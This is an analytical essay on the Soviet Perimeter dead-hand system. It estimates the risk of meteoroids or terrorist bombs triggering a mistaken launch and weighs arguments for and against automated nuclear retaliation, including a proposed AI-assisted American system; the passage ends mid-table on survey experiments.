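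NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies now publishes the military data in an online list that gives the time, place, height and energy of each fireball, and the speed of some. The sensors cover nearly the whole planet and can detect bursts as small as 0.05 kilotons. In 2022 the US Space Force also released decades of records of how fireballs' brightness changed over time, which scientists had greatly wanted, according to SatNews (2022). Details of the sensors remain classified (*The 18 May 2024 Iberian superbolide from a sunskirting orbit*, 2024).

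Engineers who design nuclear-detection systems can use this archive in peacetime to check that their systems reject hundreds of real fireballs. Its energy estimates are reasonably accurate. Chow and Brown cite a comparison with weather satellites in which the estimates for well-observed events agreed to much better than a factor of two. Individual estimates can still be far off, as with the Bering Sea fireball, which Eos lists at 173 kilotons and Chow and Brown's table lists at 49.

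The test-ban infrasound network is open to more countries, but sound travels slowly. The network is designed so that at least two of its 60 stations will detect a one-kiloton explosion anywhere on Earth. Silber, Le Pichon and Brown (2011) found that 17 stations had recorded a burst over Indonesia in October 2009, the furthest of them 17,500 kilometres away. At the speeds measured for earlier fireballs, between 259 and 341 metres a second, the sound needed at least 14 hours to get there. It would have taken about 50 minutes or more to reach even a station 1,000 kilometres away, and by then a missile fired from another continent would have landed. The estimate of the burst's energy was also imprecise, ranging from 8 to 67 kilotons, with about 50 the most likely.

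Infrasound can therefore help calm a crisis over the following hours, but it arrives too late for a leader who has ten minutes to decide. Only a call from a government with satellite data, such as one made under the 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow, could arrive in time.

Telescopes occasionally provide the best warning, by detecting an object before it reaches the atmosphere. In October 2008 astronomers discovered a small asteroid about 20 hours before it exploded over Sudan with the energy of roughly a kiloton, and they predicted where it would hit. As of September 2026, they had detected only a handful of objects before impact, all less than 10 metres across. They did not detect the Chelyabinsk object before it arrived.

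## How a meteoroid strike could lead to a launch through Perimeter

The claim that a meteoroid could set off Perimeter traces back to Barrett's 2016 RAND report, which discusses it only briefly. Barrett lists meteorite strikes in Russia among the events that could trigger the system's sensors, and includes them as one branch of a diagram. As support, he cites past airbursts, including one over the Pacific in October 1990. But his full scenario for a mistaken launch through Perimeter involves a terrorist bomb instead of a meteorite.

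Nobody has publicly reported such an incident. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 historical incidents that led to nuclear war or might have done, and none of them is a meteoroid strike. The list is incomplete, and it covers the United States better than Russia because American records are more open. It could omit a Russian near miss, though Barrett would presumably have used one if he had known of it.

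### What would have to go wrong

Barrett's diagram is a fault tree, like the one in the 2013 model he worked on. In it, Perimeter launches by mistake only if all of these conditions hold:

- Russia has a working Perimeter system.
- Russian leaders believe they are in a crisis or a conventional war with the United States.
- They switch Perimeter on.
- The system registers an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow.
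- Nuclear command links fail at nearly the same time.
- The operator lets the launch proceed.

The tree's only OR gate is under the apparent explosion, which could be a meteoroid strike or a terrorist bomb. Either must happen near Moscow and resemble an American nuclear attack.

Russia probably has a working system, given what the commander of its missile forces said in 2011. Barrett notes that Western analysts had disagreed about this, and that in 1995 Blair thought the Soviets had developed the procedures but only partly deployed them.

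The crisis can be one-sided. In Barrett's story, the United States revives a missile-defence plan in Europe, and a quarrel over oil and gas turns into a standoff between Russia and several NATO members. Russian leaders raise the alert level and secretly activate Perimeter, so Washington can't know that a broken telephone line in Moscow has become more dangerous. Barrett adds that if Russia left Perimeter on outside a crisis, a mistaken launch would be possible then too, but his tree doesn't include that route.

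Barrett's text refers to strikes "in Russia", but the tree requires one near Moscow, presumably because the sensors in his account monitor the command posts there. The Chelyabinsk meteoroid exploded roughly 1,500 kilometres from Moscow, so it would not have met this condition even during a crisis with Perimeter switched on.

The tree lists cyberterrorism, crime and technical accidents as possible causes of the lost links. It doesn't define "nearly the same time". According to Yarynich, Perimeter keeps checking for 15 minutes to an hour before it shuts itself down, so links that were already dead when the meteoroid exploded would count, and links that failed soon afterwards might too. A long outage is much more dangerous than a short one because a flash is more likely to occur during it.

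Barrett describes the operator's role in two slightly different ways. In his text, a person in the bunker makes the final decision, with little information beyond the system's own indications. In the tree, the operator is "letting Perimeter launch proceed", which could mean that the launch goes ahead unless somebody stops it, even if the operator freezes and makes no decision.

An operator in a sealed bunker would also lack the everyday knowledge that has helped officers dismiss other false alarms. In 1960, a new American warning radar in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported a Soviet missile attack with "99.9 percent certainty". Baum and colleagues recount that NORAD decided it was a false alarm partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was visiting New York.

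### A rough estimate

A circle with a radius of 100 kilometres around Moscow covers about 31,400 square kilometres, or 0.006 per cent of the Earth's surface. The highest published rate is about eight airbursts a year of at least one kiloton. If they are spread evenly over the planet, one occurs inside the circle about every 2,000 years.

The other conditions need numbers too, and most of these are invented:

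- **Perimeter is on for one day in 600.** This assumes one 30-day crisis every 50 years, which combines the 2013 model's most likely crisis rate with its longest crisis. It also assumes that Perimeter is on for the whole of each crisis and off the rest of the time.
- **The sensors mistake every airburst for a nuclear explosion.** This is very generous to the scenario.
- **There is a 1 in 100 chance that the links are down at the right time.**
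- **There is a 1 in 2 chance that the operator lets the launch proceed.** Yarynich couldn't say what he would do in that position.

Multiplying these together gives the average time between mistaken launches:

2,000 × 600 × 100 × 2 = 240 million years

Lower airburst rates make it even longer. The bottom rows of this table count only bursts of at least 20 kilotons, which are more likely than smaller ones to affect a pressure sensor on the ground.

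| Airbursts worldwide | One within 100 km of Moscow every | One mistaken launch every |
|---|---|---|
| 8 a year of at least 1 kiloton | 2,000 years | 240 million years |
| 4 a year of at least 1 kiloton | 4,100 years | 490 million years |
| 1 a year of at least 20 kilotons | 16,000 years | 1.9 billion years |
| 1 every 5 years of at least 20 kilotons | 81,000 years | 9.7 billion years |

If Perimeter is on for 30 days during a crisis, the chance of a meteoroid burst of at least one kiloton near Moscow in that time is about 1 in 25,000, using the highest rate. With the same invented values for the links and the operator, the chance of both a burst and a resulting launch is about 1 in 5 million.

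The airburst rate also sets an upper limit on the risk, whatever the invented numbers are. If Perimeter were always on, the links failed whenever a meteoroid exploded and the operator always agreed, there would be one launch every 2,000 years, or a 0.05 per cent chance each year. This unrealistic worst case is still below the 2013 model's median estimates of 0.3 and 0.9 per cent a year for a launch on an ordinary false alarm.

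That ceiling applies to a single circle of this size. If Kataev was right that each command rocket had its own sensors, a burst near any of the rocket sites might meet the sensor condition, and ten such circles would multiply the risk by ten. In the extreme case, a burst anywhere in Russia could meet it. Russia covers about 3.4 per cent of the Earth's surface, so an airburst of at least one kiloton should happen over the country every four to seven years, or between five and eleven times since Perimeter entered service in 1985. None caused a launch, so at least one of the other conditions was not met each time, most likely because the system was off.

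### The missing radiation

Barrett says a meteoroid resembles a bomb because both produce light and pressure waves. But he also describes Perimeter's sensors as detecting radioactivity, which a meteoroid doesn't produce. If Perimeter requires a radiation reading before it registers an attack, the chance of a meteoroid triggering it is zero.

Most of the former officials who described the sensors mentioned radiation, but no public source establishes whether the system requires it. The Soviet officers who worried about accidental war had strong reason to require more than a flash, since lightning or faulty wiring could also trigger a system that relied on light alone. The estimate is based on the sensors accepting every airburst, which is therefore almost certainly too high a rate.

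Barrett writes that a reliable dead hand must be able to distinguish an American attack from a Chinese attack, a terrorist bomb or a meteorite. He leaves open whether Perimeter can already do this.

Baum and colleagues point out that natural events are about as common in a crisis as in calm periods, while military exercises tend to increase when tensions are high. In their view, better monitoring is the only way to make natural events less likely to cause false alarms. With Perimeter, other measures could still help prevent a false alarm from leading to a launch, such as leaving the system off or making its communication links harder to break.

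### When one cause produces several failures

The estimate could also be too low, because the failures may not be independent. The chance of two events both happening is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where the last term is the chance of B given that A has happened. The calculation above used a 1 in 100 chance of link failure, as if the explosion and the crisis made no difference to the links.

A strong enough meteoroid blast could cut the links itself, but such bursts are so rare that they add little to the risk. A one-megaton burst occurs somewhere on Earth about once a century, so one occurs within 100 kilometres of Moscow about every 1.6 million years. Even if such a burst always cut the links, it would cause a mistaken launch only about once every two billion years, with the other values unchanged.

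The crisis itself is a bigger problem because it can disrupt communications. In Barrett's story, heavier traffic and a growing number of apparent cyberattacks cause unpredictable problems in the bunker's communication channels during the alert. If a crisis raised the chance that the links were down from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, the average time between launches would fall from 240 million years to about 5 million. Changing that one assumption makes the risk 50 times larger, though it is still tiny.

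Backup lines help only if they don't share a weak point. Suppose the bunker has three lines and each is out of order 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three are down together 0.1 per cent of the time. That rises to 10 per cent if they all run through the same building and every outage is caused by a failure there.

The United States made this mistake in 1961. On the night of 24 November, the Strategic Air Command lost contact with NORAD and the warning radars at the same time. The lines were supposed to be independent, so losing them all at once should have been close to impossible, and the officers had good reason to suspect an attack. Bomber crews started their engines. Phillips explains in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War* that the lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Fryklund (1962) reports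 in *4-Minute Nightmare* that the alarm lasted four minutes and came at the height of a crisis over Berlin.

Natural events can also disrupt several sites at once. In May 1967, a solar storm interfered with the American warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and England. National Geographic reports that officers had less than 30 minutes to work out whether the cause was natural or the Soviets were jamming the radars to hide an attack.

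The closest precedent for Perimeter's combination of signals is the Bomb Alarm System, an American network of sensors that watched for nuclear flashes near cities and military sites. NORAD's summary for the second half of 1965 lists 99 areas with sensors and 12 places that displayed the results. Phillips describes a display of lights that were green when a sensor was working normally, yellow when it was broken or out of contact, and red when it had detected a nuclear flash. Each sensor was meant to send its red signal just before the blast destroyed it.

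In November 1965, the power failed across the northeastern United States. The display showed 22 yellow lights for lost sensors and two red lights for nuclear explosions that hadn't happened. The Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian agency, went on full alert, but Phillips believes the military did not.

The two accounts of this event disagree about where the false red lights came from. Phillips implies that they came from cities inside the blackout. Baum and colleagues place them near Salt Lake City, Utah, and Charlotte, North Carolina, both far outside it, and blame faulty circuits in the display console. Both accounts rely on the same book, Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, so they don't independently confirm each other. Baum and colleagues' version is probably more reliable because it names the cities and gives a page reference. If it is correct, it isn't clear whether or how the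 power failure caused the red lights.

Even so, the display that night showed both false reports of nuclear explosions and a widespread loss of communication. A rule that treated the two together as proof of an attack would have wrongly indicated one, even without a meteoroid. A person looking at a map might have noticed that the supposed explosions were nowhere near the dead lines, but a system that reported only that both conditions had been met would not have shown this.

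A plane crash in Greenland in 1968 came close to producing both signals at once. A B-52 carrying nuclear weapons caught fire and hit the ice about 11 kilometres from the warning radar at Thule. The weapons' conventional explosives blew up, but there was no nuclear detonation. NORAD monitored Thule through a direct radio link, a bomb alarm and a relay through the B-52 itself. Phillips points out that a nuclear detonation would have turned the alarm red and silenced the other two, as a successful Soviet attack would have.

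### Terrorist bombs, other countries and network failures

A terrorist nuclear bomb is a much more plausible trigger than a meteoroid because it could satisfy several conditions by itself. It produces real radiation and a real blast, and the explosion can cut communication links. Barrett includes this last effect in his written story, but his tree lists only separate causes for the loss of communications.

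In that story, terrorists detonate a bomb near Washington two days after Russia raises its alert level, and a second bomb explodes in the Moscow region two minutes later. The official in the bunker feels the Moscow blast, sees that the system has registered a nuclear explosion and finds that the links to headquarters are down. He doesn't know about the Washington explosion, which would have strongly suggested that the United States was not the attacker. Barrett thinks the risk of blaming the Americans would be especially high if the terrorists used a weapon built by a state.

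The same official would have more reason to doubt that a meteoroid strike was a nuclear attack. The Moscow bomb also cuts off his ordinary radio and television reception, but a meteoroid exploding high in the air probably wouldn't. If Moscow's stations were still broadcasting, the city had clearly not been destroyed.

The likelihood of nuclear terrorism is very uncertain. Baum and colleagues cite a 2006 model in which Matthew Bunn estimated 0.034 attacks a year worldwide, or a 29 per cent chance of at least one in a decade. Bunn offered this as one reasonable figure among several. Twenty years have passed without an attack, but at that rate there was about an even chance of seeing none, so the record is weak evidence about the true rate.

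Suppose, with another invented figure, that one attack in 20 would strike Moscow. Moscow would then be attacked about once every 590 years. If the bomb always cuts the links, and the values for activation and the operator stay the same, there would be one mistaken launch every 700,000 years, more than 300 times as often as in the meteoroid case. The real difference could be larger, because terrorists who wanted to start a war might wait for a crisis.

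For ordinary missile warning systems, by contrast, Barrett says earlier analysis found that nuclear terrorism had a low chance of causing a false alarm compared with other events. A bomb hidden in a truck has no rocket plume or radar track for those systems to detect.

A nuclear attack on Russia by a third country, such as China, could be the hardest case for Perimeter to classify correctly. The attacker would probably hit Russia's command posts and communications at almost the same time, and in Perimeter that combination counts as evidence of an American strike. The system would correctly detect a nuclear attack but attribute it to the wrong country. Barrett hopes that Russian leaders and operators would consider this possibility before firing at the United States, but an operator cut off from headquarters would have little evidence of who had attacked.

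Network failure alone is a weaker trigger. Barrett's text includes it among the events that could set off Perimeter, but his tree also requires an apparent explosion. A cyberattack that both cut the links and inserted a false sensor reading would be more serious. Perimeter reportedly runs on a closed network, separate from the internet, but people can unknowingly carry a virus into a closed network. In 2008, a foreign intelligence agency got into classified American military systems through a flash drive plugged into a military laptop.

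American weapons could cause a similar confusion even if no one meant to attack Perimeter. If the United States disrupted Russian communications with a cyberattack or an electromagnetic pulse during a crisis, Perimeter's operators might take the silence as part of a nuclear strike. Barrett argues that just knowing such weapons exist could make the operators more likely to interpret an ordinary communications failure the same way. He suggests that the United States consider not developing electromagnetic pulse weapons that seem aimed at Russian command systems.

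### Where the half hour falls

The first sign of a meteoroid strike would normally be the flash itself. There is no missile to track, so the operator gets no thirty-minute warning. The thirty minutes in this scenario comes later, between a mistaken Russian launch and the warheads' arrival in the United States.

| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| The meteoroid explodes and the sensors react | Seconds to minutes |
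| Perimeter checks its links and the operator decides | Up to an hour or so |
| A command rocket broadcasts the launch order | Up to 30 minutes |
| The missiles fly to the United States | About 30 minutes |

The one-hour figure comes from Barrett's account, in which the operator can launch at any time "in the next hour". The time for the command rocket comes from Blair. Missiles can launch as soon as they receive the order, so the last two stages overlap for the whole force.

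The best chance to prevent a disaster is before the command rocket takes off. Unlike in a real decapitation strike, the Russian leaders are still alive. They know they switched Perimeter on, and they may have noticed that the lines to the bunker are dead. They could send someone there or try a route that doesn't depend on the failed equipment. In 1961, the Strategic Air Command settled its doubts by radio, through a B-52 flying near Thule that could contact the radar station directly. In Barrett's story, the bunker keeps some of its links to the nuclear forces after the blast, so a message might reach it through them. Outsiders don't know whether Perimeter's crew would accept such a message.

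American satellites might identify the burst as natural within minutes, and Washington could tell Moscow. But this would help only if Moscow could then contact the bunker.

Once the missiles are in flight, nobody can recall them. The Russian government could still use the hotline, which has connected Moscow and Washington since 1963, to say that the launch was a mistake and to give the number of missiles and their targets. It could also order its submarines and bombers not to attack.

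The American government could also use the time to warn people to take shelter. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a missile alert to phones across the state, which showed that a warning can go out fast. But the agency had no cancellation message ready and took 38 minutes to send one, longer than the missile's flight.

The American president would have to decide whether to believe Moscow, since a government that had attacked on purpose might tell the same story. A record of a large natural fireball near Moscow shortly before the launch would support the Russian account, if his staff connected the two events in time. He wouldn't have to retaliate within the half hour, because American submarines would survive and could fire later. If he waited, he might lose the missiles in their silos and perhaps his own life. Launching at once would send hundreds of warheads towards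 a country whose leaders hadn't ordered the attack and still had weapons to fire.

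## Arguments for and against building a dead hand

Although Perimeter could start a war by mistake, the people who built it justified it by saying that it made a mistaken launch less likely.

### A leader who can afford to wait

A leader who receives an uncertain warning risks starting a nuclear war if he fires and the warning is false, but if he waits and it is true, he may be dead before he can order a reply. A dead hand reduces the second danger because retaliation no longer depends on his survival. He can switch it on and wait to see whether anything explodes. Hoffman described the leader's reasoning to ABC News: "If it's a flock of geese, I won't make a mistake."

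Yarynich and another Russian source, Zheleznyakov, told Thompson that the system's real purpose was to let the Soviets deter themselves. They said guaranteed retaliation was meant "to cool down all these hotheads" who might push for an early launch in a crisis. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, a post on a wargaming site, quotes the passage. Blair agreed in part, telling ABC News that Perimeter relieved the pressure for a fast decision and so made a launch on a false warning less likely.

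A small calculation shows how this works. Let p be the chance that the warning is real, and s the chance that the country can still retaliate if the leader waits and the attack is real. Let M be the harm he sees in starting a war by mistake, and R the harm he sees in failing to answer a real attack. He will prefer to fire at once when

p × (1 − s) × R > (1 − p) × M

Suppose the leader thinks a mistaken war is five times as bad as a failure to retaliate. If s is only 10 per cent, he will fire once he is more than 85 per cent sure of the attack. If a dead hand raises s to 90 per cent, he will wait until he is 98 per cent sure. In the earlier invented example of missile warning, an alarm from one sensor during a severe crisis meant a 91 per cent chance of attack. This leader would fire on that alarm unless he had a dead hand.

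But if a satellite and a radar both indicated an attack in that crisis, he would be more than 99.9 per cent sure it was real and would fire with or without a dead hand. A dead hand therefore helps much less with a false warning that convinces everyone than with a doubtful one.

The argument also depends on s being high, and ensuring that the launch order is sent doesn't ensure that any missiles will be left to receive it. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes Yesin, the retired missile forces general, as saying that Perimeter works but that "we will have little left" by the time it does. If he is right, a Russian leader still has a reason to fire early.

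Blair called Perimeter's survival "a symptom of a continuing grave danger", because he believed that both countries still intended to launch on warning. If he is right, Moscow kept its plans for firing quickly even after it acquired the means to wait. Podvig's project denies that the Soviet Union ever had such a posture. In that case the Soviets meant to ride out an attack, and Perimeter may have helped make that bearable. No public account describes a leader who switched Perimeter on during an alarm and then waited, so the argument that it lets leaders wait can't be tested against a real case.

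The builders' account is believable but probably incomplete. A system that stays off until a crisis makes more sense as a way to reassure a nervous leader than as a standing threat. But the officials Hines interviewed in the 1990s talked mostly about making sure the missiles would fire. Calming the leadership may have been a welcome side effect that seemed more important in hindsight, especially to men who had spent years on the project.

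Whether a dead hand makes the world safer depends on whether it prevents more mistaken launches than it causes. In the lower of their two cases, Barrett and colleagues put the median risk of a launch on a false alarm at 0.3 per cent a year. If half of that risk comes from Russia and Perimeter prevents one in ten of those launches, it would prevent one about every 6,700 years. Of the routes to a mistaken Perimeter launch that have been roughly estimated, the most dangerous is a terrorist bomb in Moscow, which would cause one every 700,000 years. On these very uncertain estimates, the dead hand is worth having.

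That result depends on Perimeter being off nearly all the time. If Russia left it on permanently, the same terrorist route would lead to a mistaken launch about once every 1,200 years, and the system would cause more accidents than it prevented. The comparison also leaves out failures nobody has thought of, and a secret system that has never faced a real attack could have many.

### Committing to a reply that saves nobody

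Most of the theory about dead-hand systems concerns deterring the enemy. Carrying out a threat of nuclear retaliation saves nobody, because the victim's cities are already gone once the attacker's missiles have landed. A calculating survivor might therefore hold back to spare whatever remains, and an attacker who expects this has less to fear.

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued that a side can gain by giving up its freedom to choose. The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other one has to. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) apply this to automated launch in *Delegating Destruction*. A computer would launch even a suicidal nuclear strike unless somebody had programmed it to take that into account, so an automated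 threat may be easier to believe.

The threat needn't be certain to work. Schelling wrote of a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the danger comes from a risk that neither side fully controls. If q is the chance of retaliation, L the attacker's loss from it and G the gain from attacking, an attack is a bad bet when

q × L > G

If the loss is a hundred times the gain, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. This counts against removing the crew from a dead hand. Yarynich couldn't say whether he would press the button, but an attacker who faced a bunker full of such men would have to put the chance of retaliation well above 1 per cent. Replacing them with a circuit would raise that chance, but the expected loss from attacking would already far exceed the gain. The increase could still matter to a leader who believes that the other side is about to strike,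 because he may see an enormous gain in striking first.

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, imagined a Doomsday Machine, a computer connected to enough bombs to kill everyone on Earth, which would set them off if the Soviet Union took a specified action. Kahn thought the machine would frighten an enemy very effectively, but he rejected it because nobody could control it. If deterrence failed, perhaps through a misunderstanding, the machine would kill everybody. Perimeter is less extreme because it fires an existing arsenal and is switched off most of the time, but Kahn's objection still applies to it in part.

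### A deterrent the enemy didn't know about

Kahn also noticed that a driver who throws out his steering wheel has a problem if the other driver isn't looking. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) recalls the same point from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which an American bomber attacks before the Soviets have told anyone about the doomsday machine they built.

The Soviet government kept quiet about its dead hand for years. When Blair described the system in October 1993, The Independent reported that specialists consulted by the *New York Times* thought his theory unlikely but by no means impossible. Hoffman told ABC News that the scary part for him was that "they built it and nobody knew."

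The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's explanation of why the Soviets kept the system secret. They were secretive by habit, and they feared that the Americans would find a way to disable it. The reason that interested him most was that they had built it to restrain themselves, and only their own leaders needed to know about a system with that purpose. The secrecy therefore fits the view that the system was meant to calm Soviet leaders in a crisis, but it is weak evidence because habitual secretiveness would explain it just as well.

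Whatever the reason for the secrecy, Perimeter could not deter an American planner who didn't know it existed. Such a planner might have believed that a strike on Moscow would paralyse the Soviet arsenal, and the system could have retaliated only after the attack.

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), however, write in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that Washington did become aware of Perimeter and then used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it wouldn't target the Soviet leadership directly. They give no date or source, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the surprise of American specialists in 1993 and of a former CIA director years later.

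### The proposal for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both taught nuclear strategy to the American military, argue that the United States may need an automated system of its own because its leaders have less and less time to respond to an attack. Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education, has also published their article.

Lowther and McGiffin think that newer weapons will leave less time to respond than the 15 to 30 minutes ballistic missiles allow. They quote a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, would take perhaps six minutes from launch to impact. Hypersonic glide vehicles launch on a long-range missile, then manoeuvre through the atmosphere and can hide which target they are heading for until the last seconds. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and take roundabout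 routes to avoid radar. Any of these weapons might destroy parts of the command network before it could respond.

They weigh three other ways out:

- The United States could build forces that survive a first strike more reliably, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. It would then have to accept many American deaths before it responded.
- It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to strike. Lowther and McGiffin call this "antithetical to American values" but don't rule it out.
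- It could place its own fast or stealthy weapons near its rivals, so that they faced the same shortage of time and had a reason to negotiate.

The fourth option is a command system based on artificial intelligence. The president would decide in advance how to answer various attacks, and the system would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. In 2019 they wrote that the country "may need" such a system, and said their main concern was the shrinking decision time, whichever remedy the government chose.

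In 2024, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, their second article for the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, made the case more firmly, citing China's nuclear build-up, Russia's threats over Ukraine and North Korea's growing arsenal. Under its proposal, a new president would meet advisers in peacetime after the election, consider a range of possible first strikes and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster than the current system does and show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would select that response and authorise it without the president. In a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary about the change.

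Telling the adversary solves the secrecy problem, but a more important difference from Perimeter is that the automatic mode wouldn't necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion, as Field points out. It could respond to missiles in flight, while the president was still alive and reachable. Despite its name, that is automated launch on warning. It lacks the delay that is supposed to calm a crisis, and a convincing sensor error would be enough to start a war.

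Shrinking warning time is also a weaker argument for a dead hand than it looks. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers roughly 540 kilometres in six minutes, so it could hit Washington that quickly only from a ship, submarine or aircraft already close to the coast. A glide vehicle at twenty times the speed of sound covers 9,000 kilometres in about 25 minutes, which is hardly faster than an ordinary ballistic missile. But it flies lower and can turn, so radars detect it later and its destination is hard to predict. A stealthy cruise missile is slow, but it is dangerous because it might go unnoticed.

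For most of these weapons, then, the time is lost before detection. Automation can shorten the steps after detection, but it can't respond to a missile that no sensor has found, so better sensors would help more. The hard case is an undetected strike that kills the president. A system that detects explosions and lost communications, as Perimeter does, would suit that case better than one that detects missiles.

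### Replies to the proposal

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Field that the United States was unlikely to build such a system because it trusts its ability to strike back. A country whose weapons will survive an attack can manage with less warning. Lowther and McGiffin answer that a second strike comes only after a first one. That is true, but firing sooner wouldn't stop warheads already in flight. A faster reply could save American lives only by deterring the attack beforehand or by destroying Russian weapons not yet launched.

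Horowitz also objects to the data that would be used to train such software. Engineers usually use large numbers of real examples, but no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so a system for recognising an attack would have to learn from simulations, which contain their designers' assumptions. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a working-paper version of Schwartz and Horowitz's study, describes a Soviet precedent, a computer program called VRYAN that was supposed to estimate the danger of an American first strike. The Soviets fed it selected data that mostly confirmed what they already believed about American aggression.

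Lowther and McGiffin reply that they want software only for narrow tasks, such as judging whether an infrared signal comes from a long-range missile, and that existing sensors collect abundant data for this. Their argument is reasonable for rocket launches, which happen often. But recognising a nuclear attack also requires judging how many missiles there are, where they are going and why anyone would have fired them, and examples for those judgements are still scarce.

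The main proposed safeguard is to have several algorithms of different design assess the same data, with a person stepping in if they disagree. Each algorithm has weaknesses, but a fatal error would require those weaknesses to coincide. Dual phenomenology relies on the same reasoning and has the same limit. Algorithms that learned from the same simulations, or read the same faulty sensor, can all make the same mistake, and no person checks the result when they agree.

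An enemy might also create a false signal on purpose. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that any system trusted with nuclear decisions would have to resist opponents who manipulate its input data, which engineers have found very hard to achieve. *Out of the Loop Again* describes a series of war games in which officers, officials and academics played through a tense crisis. Some groups had secret access to the enemy's nuclear command network, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of those groups chose to launch a nuclear attack. A hackable command system may therefore tempt an enemy to strike, even if the hack never triggers a launch.

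The president would choose every response in advance, which Lowther and McGiffin argue would keep him in charge, but the system would determine whether an attack was happening. He would also have to choose without knowing the circumstances, and an actual attack might not match any of his scenarios. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) discusses such a case in an essay about a film in which a single missile of unknown origin heads for the United States. The missile might have been launched by accident or by a rogue officer, and its warhead might not explode, so nothing would be gained by retaliating before someone had worked out what it was.

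The peacetime planning session that Lowther and McGiffin suggest is a good idea even without the automatic mode. They say that presidents don't take part in the exercises that rehearse a nuclear attack, so the one person who can give the order has never practised.

### Securing retaliation while people decide

Governments have found several ways to make retaliation likely without letting a machine decide whether to launch. Each protects a different part of the process and can fail in a different way.

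| Arrangement | What it preserves | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines | The weapons | An enemy learns to find them, or no order reaches them |
| Airborne command posts | A place from which to send orders | They don't take off in time, or an enemy takes their departure for preparation to attack |
| Emergency Rocket Communications System (retired) | A radio link | An enemy mistakes the rocket for an attack |
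| Predelegation | The authority to fire | An officer uses it when he shouldn't |
| British letters of last resort | The leader's wishes | A captain mistakes a communications failure for the destruction of his country |

The United States relies mainly on submarines to guarantee retaliation, and Britain relies on them entirely. Because submarines can wait, their captains can more easily tell an accidental loss of communications from an attack. If accidental failures last an hour on average, and the chance of one lasting longer than t hours is e^(−t), about 78 per cent would outlast a 15-minute wait, the shortest period in Yarynich's account of Perimeter. Only about six in a million would outlast a 12-hour wait. A submarine captain can wait that long, but a commander of missiles in silos under attack may not be able to.

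This advantage could shrink. *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk interview, raises the possibility that future software could detect submarines from faint traces in sensor data, which would leave countries that rely on them with something closer to the Soviet problem. The same interview says that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States doesn't. Russia does keep a larger share of its warheads on land, where an attacker can target them, but that is as much a reason to hide them better as to build a dead hand.

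Airborne command posts, which Dunnmon (2016) lists as part of the American NC3 network, can take over if headquarters are lost. From February 1961 to July 1990, the Strategic Air Command kept one in the air at all times with a general aboard, and its crew could send orders to bombers and launch Minuteman missiles by radio. The United States then began keeping the aircraft ready on the ground, which is cheaper but means a surprise attack could catch them before they take off. They could also take off on a false alarm, as the Pacific command post did in June 1980.

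The Emergency Rocket Communications System, the American counterpart of Perimeter's command rockets, was in service on a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri from 1967 to 1991. It could only relay orders, so it was no use if everyone entitled to give them was dead. Its launch would also have looked like any other Minuteman launch to a Russian satellite.

Aircraft and rockets can transmit a launch order, and predelegation allows somebody outside the capital to give one. The risk, as Bundy warned Kennedy, is that a commander who cannot reach the president could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. A government can reduce this risk by requiring two commanders to agree or by limiting the authority to the period after a confirmed nuclear explosion. The second restriction makes predelegation resemble Perimeter as Yarynich described it, except that no machine is needed to transfer the authority.

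Britain's letters combine the prime minister's decision with the submarine captain's judgement. The prime minister writes them on taking office, and officials destroy them unopened when he or she leaves. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the choice to the captain and putting the submarine under an ally's command. Before opening the letter, the captain must establish that Britain has been destroyed. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air.

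With the letters, as in Lowther and McGiffin's plan, a leader chooses in peacetime what to do after an attack. But a person reads the letter after the explosions, with time to look for other evidence. The letters also don't visibly commit Britain to retaliating, since a prime minister may have written "don't". That makes them a weak threat by Schelling's logic, but the threat may be strong enough under the inequality above, because an attacker can't be confident that the letter tells the captain to hold back.

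None of these arrangements removes the conflict between making retaliation certain and preventing an unwanted launch. Together, though, they leave an attacker little hope of escaping retaliation. For a country that can afford submarines and keep them hidden, they remove most of the reason to build a dead hand. A country with a small arsenal in known locations has fewer options, so the argument for automation is stronger there.

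### Automated threats as a tool of coercion

The arguments so far concern using a dead hand to respond to a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (the critic Field interviewed) asked whether a state could also use an automated launch system to get its way in a crisis it had started.

In survey experiments in Britain, respondents read about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, he announced that artificial intelligence would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed his orders.

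The first study randomly assigned 800 members of the public to read one of the two versions. The second repeated the test with new respondents and milder wording, which omitted the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The third used the milder wording on 117 members of Parliament. Because this sample was small, each MP read both versions, in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 (800) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
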